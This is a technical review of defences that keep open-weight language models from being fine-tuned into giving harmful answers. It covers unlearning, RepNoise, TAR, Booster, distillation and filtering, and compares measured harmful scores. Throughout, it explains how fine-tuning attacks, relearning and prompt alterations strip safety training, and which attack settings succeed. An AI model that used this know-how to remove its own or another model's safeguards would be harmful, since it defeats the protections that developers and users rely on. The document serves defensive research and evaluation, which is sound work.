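A model that passes a fine-tuning test may still be vulnerable to other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers can often manipulate its prompts or internal states with fewer resources than they would need to train it.

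### Conditions for a successful defence

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out what a defence should achieve when the attacker has a limited training budget. They call a model immunized if it meets three conditions, and add an optional fourth.

The main condition is resistance. Let $f(t)$ be the model's harmfulness after $t$ updates of the attack, and let $\varphi$ be the highest value that the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that

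$$f(t) \leq \varphi \quad \text{for every } t$$

so no amount of fine-tuning is enough. Weak resistance means that $f$ stays below $\varphi$ for as many updates as possible, ideally more than the attacker can afford. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who controls the training settings but has a limited budget.

How hard the test is depends on the harmfulness threshold $\varphi$. Rosati and colleagues recommend setting it to the original model's harmfulness before any attack. A looser standard requires only that the defended model be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. They regard this as a research goal, not a real defence. For example, prefix augmentation on Llama-2 met only the looser standard after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

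The table is a checklist based on the conditions and their advice on testing. It also includes repeated runs, which the 2024 retest showed to be necessary.

| Condition | What a test should check |
|---|---|
| Resistance | Set $\varphi$ in advance. Vary the amount of data, the number of epochs and the learning rate, from a rate too low to teach anything to one that ruins the model. Repeat each attack with several seeds. |
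| Stability | Before the attack, compare general ability, over-refusal and resistance to adversarial prompts with the original model's. |
| Generalization | Attack with examples that the defence never used. Then leave a whole category of harm out of the defence and attack with that. |
| Trainability (optional) | Fine-tune on a harmless task that the model does badly at first, and check that it learns about as quickly as the original. |
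| Attacks aimed at the defence | Let the attacker know how the defence works, and report what breaks it. |

The retest by Qi and colleagues shows why stability needs several measures. The later version of TAR scored 55.0% on MMLU, down from 65.7%, but its score on GSM8k, a mathematics benchmark, fell much further, from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also became less safe outside biology, giving harmful answers to 18.8% of HEx-PHI requests, up from 4.3%.

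Trainability is optional because a model that can't learn anything new is still protected. But many people fine-tune models for ordinary work, and Rosati and colleagues expect them to look for ways to undo a defence that interferes with that work.

### Why one attack size is not enough

Testing with a single attack can rank defences wrongly, even when the test is otherwise careful. Suppose two defences have the following invented harmful scores after attacks of different sizes.

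| Harmful examples | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 62% | 85% |
| Defence B | 2% | 15% | 30% | 38% | 44% | 50% |

After fine-tuning on 50 examples, A looks three times as safe as B, but after 500, B is clearly safer. A resists the attack for longer and then fails sharply, while B weakens early but limits the damage. If the defender's threshold is 20%, A reaches it after about 75 examples and B after about 23, assuming linear interpolation between the measured points.

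A provider that can keep most harmful examples out of a customer's data might prefer A. Someone releasing the weights might prefer B, although an attacker could collect more examples and test whether B still resists fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues found a case in which attack strength changed whether a defence appeared to work. They tuned the settings of Booster, a defence that trains against a simulated harmful update, and tested it on Qwen3-8B using a weakened attack with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. With tuning, Booster's score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 (lower is better). Under the full-strength attack, every version of the defences in that experiment scored at least 0.82.

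Researchers can test the model at intervals during a single fine-tuning run and plot its scores against the number of updates. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, does this and condenses the results into a measure called the tamper resistance integral. An average over the curve depends on where the curve ends. In the invented example, A's average harmful score is lower than B's up to 100 examples (13% versus 27%) but higher up to 500 examples (56% versus 42%). Researchers should therefore report the curve alongside any summary number.

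### When refusals and content safety disagree

A model can refuse less often and still produce less harmful text. For example, a model that refuses a fifth of harmful requests and gives vague, useless replies to the rest is probably less dangerous than one that refuses half and answers the rest in detail.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, found a possible example. They combined Booster with Vaccine, which makes a model's internal states more robust to shifts, and called the result VaccineBooster. They aligned separate versions of Llama-2-7B with Booster, Vaccine and VaccineBooster, then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples. Before this attack, each version refused all ten test requests. The table shows the results after the attack. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's moderation tool and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

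| Defence | Refusal rate | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |

VaccineBooster produced the safest content, but the Booster-only version kept the most refusals. Booster-only refused five of the ten requests and VaccineBooster refused two, a difference that Akram and colleagues report isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.35$). They ran each setting once, without fixing the random seed. When they trained VaccineBooster again with identical settings, it refused 40% of requests instead of 20%. They estimate that a reliable test would need about 40 requests to distinguish refusal rates of 50% and 20%, and several hundred to distinguish 50% from 40%.

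The experiment also had no undefended model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether any of the defences helped. Because the attack data was entirely harmful, there was no customer task on which to measure accuracy. The study is useful mainly as a warning about measurement.

Its third measure, a keyword-based harm score, illustrates the problem because it counted words such as "illegal" and "harm", which also appear in refusals. A polite refusal could score 30 out of 100, while a dangerous answer without any of the listed words scored zero. For two of the three defences, the score improved after the attack, probably because the model had stopped refusing. The refusal count had a similar flaw, since it treated any answer containing "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, even one that gave a warning and then complied.

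A clearer report would sort answers into refusals, useful harmful answers, and replies that are neither. This matters especially for unlearning, which can leave a model producing nonsense.

### Isolating the effect of unlearning

Testing whether unlearning itself slows a fine-tuning attack requires models that differ only in the relevant parts of the loss. The models should start from the same weights and train on the same requests and the same retain data for the same number of updates.

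| Model | Refusal training with harmful openings | Unlearning | Token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (retain loss only) | no | no | no |
| Refusal only | yes | no | no |
| Unlearning only | no | yes | no |
| DOOR | yes | yes | no |
| W-DOOR | yes | yes | yes |

The control is necessary because the retain data can weaken refusals by itself. When a loss term is removed, the others should keep their DOOR weights so that refusal training is equally strong in the refusal-only model and in DOOR.

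Each model would then undergo the same attacks, which should include fine-tuning on purely harmful data, harmless data and mixtures with several harmful ratios, using both full and low-rank updates. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each model, because the rate that does the most damage to one may not be the worst for another. The test requests can't come from HEx-PHI, because DOOR's training used all of that dataset's requests. Several hundred requests from another source would be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. Repeating the training for both the defence and the attack would show how much the results vary by chance.

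With $H(b)$ for the harmful score after an attack of size $b$, the contribution of unlearning is

$$\Delta(b) = H_{\text{refusal only}}(b) - H_{\text{DOOR}}(b)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means adding unlearning reduced the harm. If $\Delta$ is large for small attacks but shrinks to zero for larger ones, unlearning only delays the loss of safety. If it stays positive as the attack grows, the protection lasts longer, provided DOOR's answers haven't turned into nonsense. Using the same formula to compare W-DOOR with DOOR, instead of DOOR with refusal only, gives the contribution of the token weights. Comparing the unlearning-only model with the control would show whether unlearning offers any resistance without refusal training.

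## Does adding unlearning slow a fine-tuning attack?

Adding unlearning to refusal training probably slows a fine-tuning attack, but not for long. In the closest published test, after every attack that used only harmful data, models trained with both methods gave fewer harmful answers than models trained only to refuse. On two of the three models, that advantage fell by about half as the attack grew.

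Adding unlearning may slow a fine-tuning attack by making harmful answers less likely at the start, so the attacker has to raise their probability by more. How much this helps depends on how quickly training can raise a very small probability.

### A toy model with two answers

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a model can answer a request in two ways, with a harmful answer of probability $p$ or a refusal of probability $1-p$. The log-odds of the harmful answer are

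$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so $z$ is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when the model favours the refusal. The attacker trains on the loss $-\log p$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $z$ rises at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 1 - p = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

Rearranging gives $dt = (1+e^{z})\,dz$. Integrating from the starting value $z_0$ up to zero gives the time the attacker needs to make the harmful answer as likely as the refusal:

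$$T = -z_0 + 1 - e^{z_0}$$

If $z_0 = -5$, the harmful answer starts with a probability of about 0.67% and the attack takes 6.0 units of time. If unlearning lowers $z_0$ to $-10$, the starting probability is about 150 times smaller, but the attack takes only 11.0 units. Each further tenfold cut in the probability adds 2.3 units, because the attack moves at almost full speed while $p$ is small.

In this model, even extreme suppression delays an attack only a little. Safe Unlearning raised Mistral's perplexity on harmful answers to about 763,000, which corresponds to log-odds of roughly $-13.5$ for a typical token. An attacker starting there would need 14.5 units, less than two and a half times as long as one starting from $-5$.

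The toy model has only two possible answers, so making refusal more likely is the same as making the harmful answer less likely, and the calculation can't show any benefit specific to unlearning. The model's attacker also changes $z$ directly, whereas a real attacker changes weights. If unlearning has damaged the parts of the network that produce harmful answers, the same weight update may have less effect.

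Real answers also have many tokens, which helps the attacker. Fine-tuning supplies the correct preceding text at every position and raises the probability of all the answer's tokens at once, so making a hundred tokens unlikely doesn't make the attack a hundred times longer than making one token unlikely.

Finally, the toy model always keeps the harmful answer as a possible output, so fine-tuning can make it likely again. A model that had truly lost the relevant facts might agree to help but get those facts wrong.

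### Refusal training plus NPO under attack

No one appears to have published a fine-tuning test of DOOR or W-DOOR yet, and Zhang and colleagues tested Safe Unlearning only against prompt attacks. However, *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran fine-tuning attacks on a similar combination of losses as a comparison for its own defence, which makes a model collapse when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

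Yi and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B in several ways. One version of each model trained on 5,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 5,000 helpful conversations. Another trained on the same data with an added NPO term for 5,000 harmful answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\log r(y^h)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the safe and helpful answers, and $r(y^h)$ is the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model. Like DOOR, the loss combines refusal training, a retain loss and unlearning, but it has no prefix augmentation. Comparing the two versions gives a good estimate of what unlearning adds.

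The unlearning is weaker than DOOR's, though. The printed formula omits the $2/\beta$ factor and implies $\beta = 1$, so the multiplier on the unlearning gradient starts at 0.5, compared with 1 in DOOR. Once the harmful answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, the multiplier is about 0.01, compared with 0.18 in DOOR.

The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it with LoRA on 100 to 500 harmful examples for 20 epochs. They used batches of ten, so the largest attack made 1,000 updates. A classifier then judged the models' answers to 1,000 BeaverTails requests that were not in the attack data. The table shows the harmful scores.

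| Model | Training | 100 examples | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Refusals only | 13.0 | 25.0 | 36.4 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| | Refusals and NPO | 1.3 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| | Difference | 11.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | Refusals only | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| | Refusals and NPO | 1.2 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| | Difference | 5.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
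| Qwen2-7B | Refusals only | 6.1 | 17.0 | 21.7 | 30.6 | 36.7 |
| | Refusals and NPO | 3.4 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| | Difference | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

Adding unlearning with NPO lowered harmful scores in all 15 comparisons. Against the smallest attack on Llama, it cut the score tenfold. On Llama and Gemma, the difference was largest for medium-sized attacks and shrank for larger ones, as one would expect if unlearning only delays the damage. On Qwen, the difference had not begun to shrink at 500 examples.

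The table also gives a rough estimate of the delay. The Llama model with NPO reached a harmful score of about 44 after training on 500 examples, and the refusal-only model did so after 400. I estimated the other delays by linear interpolation between the points in the table. To reach a given score, the NPO models needed about 100 to 150 more examples than the refusal-only models on Llama, 45 to 60 more on Gemma and 50 to 95 more on Qwen. Each extra example added two updates in these attacks, so the delay was roughly 100 to 300 updates.

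The delay stayed fairly constant on Gemma, much as in the toy model, where a lower starting point adds a fixed amount of time. But the larger attacks had more varied examples as well as more updates, so it's unclear which overcame the unlearning.

Yi and colleagues also tracked two Llama models through an attack with 500 harmful examples, one trained with NPO and one with RepNoise, the defence that makes internal states on harmful text resemble noise. At first, both had lower harmful scores than an undefended model and higher losses on harmful answers, including answers outside the attack data. Their losses then fell as quickly as the undefended model's, and all three models reached roughly similar levels after about 400 updates, although NPO still had an 8.4-point advantage at the end of the largest attack in the table.

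RepNoise did worse in the main tests. After the 500-example attack on Qwen, its harmful score was 45.3, higher than the refusal-only model's 36.7. NPO's small advantage therefore doesn't extend to all unlearning methods.

When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the SST2 sentiment data, unlearning helped Llama more than Qwen. At a harmful ratio of 25%, unlearning lowered Llama's score from 30.2 to 19.4 and Qwen's from 21.8 to 19.1. The published mixed-data results for Gemma with NPO are identical in every column to those of another defence, probably because of a copying error.

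Unlearning had little effect on how well the models learned ordinary customers' tasks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on SST2 after fine-tuning was 92.5% with NPO and 93.0% without it, and the models did slightly better with NPO on the other two tasks.

### How much harder could the attack be?

This was a fairly easy test for the defence because the harmful answers used for unlearning came from the same dataset as the attacker's examples, although the examples themselves were different. An attacker who trained the model on another kind of harm might have less suppression to overcome.

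The attack's learning rate was also a fiftieth of the one used for alignment. A provider could enforce such a low rate, but someone with the weights could raise it and probably get past the unlearning in fewer updates. Yi and colleagues report one score for each setting and don't show how much scores vary across repeated runs. The final 4.5-point difference on Gemma is about twice the standard error from the choice of test requests alone, so another run could give a noticeably different result.

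Full fine-tuning may be harder to resist than LoRA. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks (2026)* argues that researchers designed most alignment-stage defences for methods like LoRA and have not thoroughly tested them against full fine-tuning. It did not test NPO, but it did test Vaccine, which trains a model to tolerate shifts in its internal states. Under full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vaccine did no better than ordinary safety training in any of nine comparisons, and usually did worse. In Yi and colleagues' LoRA tests on three much larger models, Vaccine had a lower average harmful score than refusal training on all three.

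A delay of a few hundred updates is not unusual in this field. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when outside teams attack them. Yi and colleagues tested NPO as an outside team, though they were promoting a rival method.

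### Why does the protection fade?

Yi and colleagues blame the model's general adaptability. Unlearning targets particular harmful knowledge but leaves the model's language skills, knowledge of the world and ability to learn from examples mostly intact. They argue that a capable model can use these general abilities to learn what the attacker wants, even if unlearning has disrupted the way it originally produced the harmful answer.

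The experiment fits this explanation, but it doesn't rule out a simpler one. The original route may have survived with its output suppressed, and the attack may have just removed the suppression. Under either explanation, the model would resist at first and then give harmful answers to new requests.

Many of the requests in these tests take no special knowledge to answer. One of the published examples asks for the best place to drive over the speed limit, which any model that knows about roads can answer once it is willing to. Unlearning can't prevent that answer without also destroying ordinary knowledge. The harmful score therefore measures a model's willingness to answer much more than its knowledge of dangerous facts.

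In another example, when asked how to make an illegal drug, the attacked NPO model said the exact process was a closely guarded secret. The classifier marked this answer as harmful too. One example can't show that unlearning left the model less useful to an attacker, but grading answers for usefulness might reveal a benefit that the harmful score doesn't measure.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks (2026)* offers an explanation based on a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers that vary mostly along a few dominant directions. According to the paper, existing unlearning methods mostly change these dominant directions, which later training easily restores. They hardly touch the minor directions, where changes are harder to reverse. The paper's own method targets the minor directions and slows recovery on tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, which gives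 some support to the explanation. The result also suggests that the quick recovery after NPO isn't inevitable, although nobody appears to have combined this method with refusal training and repeated Yi and colleagues' attack.

### Recovering forgotten facts

Early studies of unlearning had shown the same weakness before anyone applied NPO to refusals. When researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of the original material, the forgotten knowledge quickly returned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning (2026)* traces this finding back to 2023, and Yi and colleagues list Deeb and Roger (2024) and Łucki and colleagues (2024) among the studies that exposed flaws in unlearning.

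Newer methods have not solved the problem. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning (2026)* used TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, to compare several unlearning methods on a Llama 2 model. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the forgotten questions and answers and measured how quickly its responses came to match the original wording. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered rapidly, as did models trained to reply that they didn't know, a method that resembles refusal training.

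The paper's method, DareU, resisted fine-tuning better than these, but not as well as a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The comparison with the retrained model matters because fine-tuning on the forgotten answers would teach them to any model, even one that had never seen them. We can conclude that the unlearned model still held some of the information only if it relearns the answers faster than the retrained model learns them.

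An unlearning method can also score almost perfectly before a fine-tuning attack and still be vulnerable to it. *BLADE (2026)* describes an unlearning method and tests it on TOFU with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. After the larger model had unlearned 1% of the authors in TOFU, a language model judged its answers. On a combined score for forgetting, knowledge of the other authors and writing quality, BLADE scored 0.97 out of 1 and NPO scored 0.64. The researchers then fine-tuned models on the forgotten material for one epoch, and they acknowledge that both BLADE and PDU, the next best method in the judged test, suffered under this attack.

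Training on harmless data can also bring forgotten material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless data in the same format as the forgotten material, but about different people or things, restored the forgotten answers, while harmless data about the same people or things in a different format did not. Earlier work on the BLUR benchmark concluded that similarity of topic was the main factor, so it isn't settled whether format or topic matters more.

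If the risk depends on format, a provider can't judge a customer's data by its topic alone. Format might matter because unlearning teaches the model not to answer a certain form of question, and training on that form makes it answer again. This would resemble the 2023 attack with identity-shifting data, in which harmless exchanges taught the model a way of responding that carried over to harmful requests. But TOFU contains no refusals or dangerous requests, so the similarity is only suggestive.

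### Suppression and removal

These experiments give a practical way to tell whether an unlearning method has removed information or only suppressed it. Information has been removed if recovering it is as hard as learning it for the first time, and only suppressed if the model no longer gives it but the weights still make it easy to recover.

Let $T_{\text{unlearned}}$ be the number of updates that an unlearned model needs to reach a certain score on the forgotten material, and $T_{\text{never}}$ the number needed by a similar model that never saw it. Then

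$$R = \frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{never}}}$$

is a simple measure of removal. A value near zero means that the information was almost intact, and a value near 1 suggests that it was gone. If the first model needs 50 updates and the second needs 1,000, $R$ is 0.05. A stricter version trains both models on some of the forgotten facts and tests them on others, so that the training data can't supply the answers.

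High perplexity on harmful answers doesn't show that adding unlearning slows a fine-tuning attack, because in the toy model even a very improbable answer soon becomes likely again. A good result on $R$ would be much stronger evidence.

Examining a model's internal states can help show whether unlearning removed knowledge, but it can also mislead. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from a model's internal states. The probes found nothing useful in a model unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes the internal states on hazardous text towards a random direction. In a model unlearned with another method, ELM, the knowledge was still there, and putting Hindi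 filler text before the unchanged questions raised accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model.

Even the RMU result is less clear-cut than the probes suggest. Only about 40% of that model's answers had the requested format, and about 40% of those were correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers counted the badly formatted answers as guesses, which lowered the overall score to around 30%.

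Four of the eight methods, including TAR and RepNoise, withstood the altered prompts but reduced the model's general ability. Jang and colleagues point out that some of the methods' robustness may come from that loss. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, whether an attacker or an honest customer, would also have to repair it. The study did not test fine-tuning attacks, so its evidence that RMU removes knowledge applies only to prompts and probes.

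### Copying the behaviour into a new model

If suppressed information remains in the old weights, a developer could try training new weights that don't contain it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning (2025)* tests this with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions.

The paper begins with an ideal teacher, a model that behaves as if it had never learned the unwanted material. The researchers trained two students to match its outputs, one starting from a model that already had the unwanted ability and the other from random weights. Only the student that started from random weights was robust to relearning. The other imitated the teacher but could still quickly regain the old ability.

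Both students learned to behave in the same way, so the difference in how quickly they relearned must come mainly from what the first student's weights had kept. This is the clearest evidence that a model's outputs don't show whether it has lost an ability. It is also evidence that general adaptability doesn't explain all recovery.

A real developer has no ideal teacher, so the paper then uses an unlearned model instead:

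1. The researchers apply one of three unlearning methods to a trained model. One combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, another makes the model's predictions on the unwanted material as uncertain as possible, and the third is RMU.
2. They create a second model with the same design and random weights.
3. They train the second model to match the first one's predictions.

With $\pi_u$ for the unlearned teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the new model, the distillation loss is

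$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y$ is a training text. The new model never receives the teacher's weights. It can learn only what shows in the teacher's predictions, so a suppressed ability that leaves no trace there isn't passed on.

The distilled models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they copied. RMU was one of the three methods, so a model can pass Jang and colleagues' probe test and still belong to a class that distillation makes more robust. This comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models, but it is a good reason not to accept a probe's failure as proof that the knowledge was removed.

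Distillation takes much more compute than DOOR, which trains a finished model for ten epochs on a few hundred examples. A distilled model starts untrained and has to learn grammar, facts, reasoning and everything else the developer wants to keep. For a large model, that could take a substantial fraction of the original training compute.

Distillation would also preserve any harmful ability that the teacher still shows. After Safe Unlearning, Llama and Mistral gave useful answers to nearly all the harmless questions on related topics. A distilled copy would learn this related knowledge, and an attacker could build on it. The copy's refusals might be just as shallow, because the teacher it learns from refuses in the first few words. Distilling a DOOR model and then attacking the copy would show whether the harmful answers are gone.

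### Leaving the material out of pretraining

The most thorough approach is to filter the unwanted material out of the original training data, so the model has nothing to unlearn. Hossain and colleagues call such safeguards "ignorance-based" and distinguish them from refusal-based safeguards, the kind they tested.

The retrained model in the TOFU experiment is a small example of this approach. It never saw the forgotten authors, and it resisted relearning better than every unlearned model. But the facts about those authors appear nowhere else, so leaving out a few hundred questions is enough to remove them. Knowledge about chemistry or computer security is spread across textbooks, news stories, forums and scientific papers, and much of it has legitimate uses. A strict filter would remove some of that useful knowledge, but a loose one would leave enough for the model to reconstruct what was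 missing.

Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so a developer who later finds a gap in the filter has to train the model again, whereas unlearning can be added to a finished model in hours or days. An attacker who already has the filtered-out material can also put it in the fine-tuning data or the prompt.

A model can write a hateful article or a threatening message using only ordinary vocabulary and general knowledge of people. Filtering out particular documents offers little protection against harms like these, so the developer still depends on the model's refusals surviving fine-tuning.

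## Which training objectives anticipate the attacker's updates?

DOOR's loss measures how the model behaves with its current weights. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in how fast fine-tuning changes them. RepNoise, TAR, Booster, SEAM and CTRAP each add a term that accounts for what happens during an attack. These five methods start from different losses, and of the five, only SEAM has separate terms for refusal and unlearning, as DOOR does.

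| Defence | Trains refusals | Makes harmful answers less likely | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | no, starts from a model that already refuses | yes | Makes internal states on harmful text resemble noise |
| TAR | yes, after a simulated attack | yes, after a simulated attack | Trains the attacked model to prefer refusals |
| Booster | yes | only indirectly | Limits how much one harmful update lowers the loss on harmful answers |
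| SEAM | yes | yes | Makes harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other |
| CTRAP | yes | only indirectly | Makes a harmful update push the model towards repeating one word |

The formulas below use three average cross-entropy losses: $L_H(\theta)$ on harmful answers, $L_R(\theta)$ on refusals and $L_B(\theta)$ on harmless examples. An attacker lowers $L_H$ by moving the weights against its gradient, $g_H$.

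### Turning harmful representations into noise

Unlearning can change a model's output while its intermediate layers still carry the information needed to write a harmful answer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, therefore train the internal states as well. The RepNoise loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = L_B(\theta) - \beta L_H(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(Z \mid \text{harmful text}) \,\big\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

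The first term is a retain loss and the second is gradient ascent. The third compares $Z$, the model's internal states as it reads harmful text, with Gaussian noise, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. If the states looked like the same noise whatever the text, they would contain no information about it, and an attacker would have to rebuild them. The third term estimates the mismatch from samples at each layer, using maximum mean discrepancy.

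Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails at three learning rates. The table shows the average harmfulness score, rated from 0 to 1 by a classifier, at the lowest and highest rates.

| Training before the attack | No attack | 1,000 examples, low rate | 10,000, low rate | 1,000, high rate | 10,000, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
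| 10,000 more refusals | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent and retain loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Extra refusals gave no protection. RepNoise without the noise term (fourth row) helped against the weakest attack but hardly at all against the others, much as NPO only delayed the attacks in Yi and colleagues' tests. Adding the noise term kept the score at or below 0.13 in all six attacks, so the noise mattered far more than the unlearning in this experiment.

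A control in the same experiment shows a weakness of the score. A network that started with random weights and no knowledge scored 0.86 after training on 10,000 examples at the low rate, because it had learned to imitate harmful text and the classifier marked the imitation as harmful.

Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise does not reduce a model's general ability. Yi and colleagues found at most a small loss of accuracy when they fine-tuned RepNoise models on ordinary tasks. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the SST2 sentiment task was 91.6% with RepNoise and 93.0% with plain refusal training. On news sorting and school mathematics, average accuracy was slightly higher with RepNoise.

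### Training on a simulated attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, has the developer attack the model during training. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It makes a copy of the model and trains the copy on harmful data for several updates.
2. It measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers refusals to harmful answers.
3. It changes the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave a stronger preference for refusals.

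Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the added term as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(A(\theta))\big]$$

where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, and the average covers several kinds of attack. A retain term trains on harmless text and penalises changes in the model's internal states on that text.

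*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that TAR's safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. But the outside retest described earlier recovered most of the hazardous biology knowledge that a TAR model had supposedly lost, and found that a later version could barely do school mathematics. TAR simulates much shorter attacks than a real attacker can run. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, each simulated attack had between 4 and 16 updates, so resistance to a thousand updates would have to carry over from those short runs.

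Booster simulates only one update. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty on how much that update lowers the loss on harmful answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Booster}} = L_R(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_H(\theta) - L_H\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{g_H}{\|g_H\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the current harmful loss minus the harmful loss after a step of length $\alpha$ in the attacker's direction. The program treats that step as a fixed shift to avoid computing second derivatives, so the penalty's gradient is $\lambda$ times the harmful gradient before the step minus the harmful gradient after it.

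Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the harmful loss is $L_H = w^2$ and the refusal loss is $L_R = (w-4)^2$. Refusal training pulls $w$ towards 4 and an attacker pulls it towards 0. With Huang and colleagues' settings of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, one Booster step from $w = 3$ goes like this:

1. The harmful loss is 9 and its gradient is 6.
2. Dividing the gradient by its own size gives 1, so the simulated attack moves $w$ from 3 to 2.9. There the harmful loss is 8.41, a drop of 0.59, and its gradient is 5.8.
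3. The penalty contributes a gradient of $5 \times (6 - 5.8) = 1$.
4. The refusal loss contributes $2 \times (3-4) = -2$, so the total is $-1$.
5. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 3.1. Refusal training alone would have raised it to 3.2.

If training continues, $w$ settles at 3.5 instead of 4. A harmful step from 3.5 lowers the harmful loss by 0.69, compared with 0.79 from 4, but the harmful loss also starts lower, at 12.25 instead of 16. Unlearning instead raises the harmful loss without accounting for its slope.

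With one weight, this model can make the slope gentler only by lowering the loss. A model with billions of weights may be able to combine a high loss with a gentle slope, but Huang and colleagues' measurements on Llama2-7B suggest that some of the trade-off remains. Their Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the refusal-trained model, but its loss fell so slowly during the attack that it was clearly higher than the other model's after 2,000 updates.

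In the main test, they aligned Llama2-7B with 5,000 refusals and used another 5,000 harmful examples for the simulated step. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples from a mix of SST2 and harmful data. The table shows the harmful scores.

| Defence | No harmful data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
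| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

Booster also had slightly higher average accuracy on SST2 than refusal training (93.0% versus 90.4%), but took about three and a half times as long to train. Booster's protection weakened under larger attacks. With 10% harmful data, raising the total from 1,000 to 2,500 examples increased Booster's harmful score from 8.3 to 50.9 and refusal training's from 33.7 to 75.3.

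The harmful score depends heavily on the settings. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased it from 8.3 to 72.4, far above the score for plain refusal training. A developer who fixes these settings before release can't retune them for the attack that comes later.

Booster does much better when most of the customer's data is harmless. In Yi and colleagues' tests with mixed data, it cut the average harmful score on Qwen2-7B from 15.4 to 2.7. When all the data was harmful, Booster averaged 26.8 on the same model, worse than refusal training's 22.4.

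*Antibody* uses nearly the same penalty but recalculates $\lambda$ at every update. If the refusal update already makes the harmful slope gentler by at least a set minimum, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is just large enough for the update to reach that minimum. In the one-weight example, $\lambda$ would have to be slightly above 10, which would cancel the refusal update. With many weights, the adjustment removes only the part of the update that would make the slope steeper. A second stage, which needs the provider's cooperation, gives less weight to examples that look harmful during the customer's fine-tuning.

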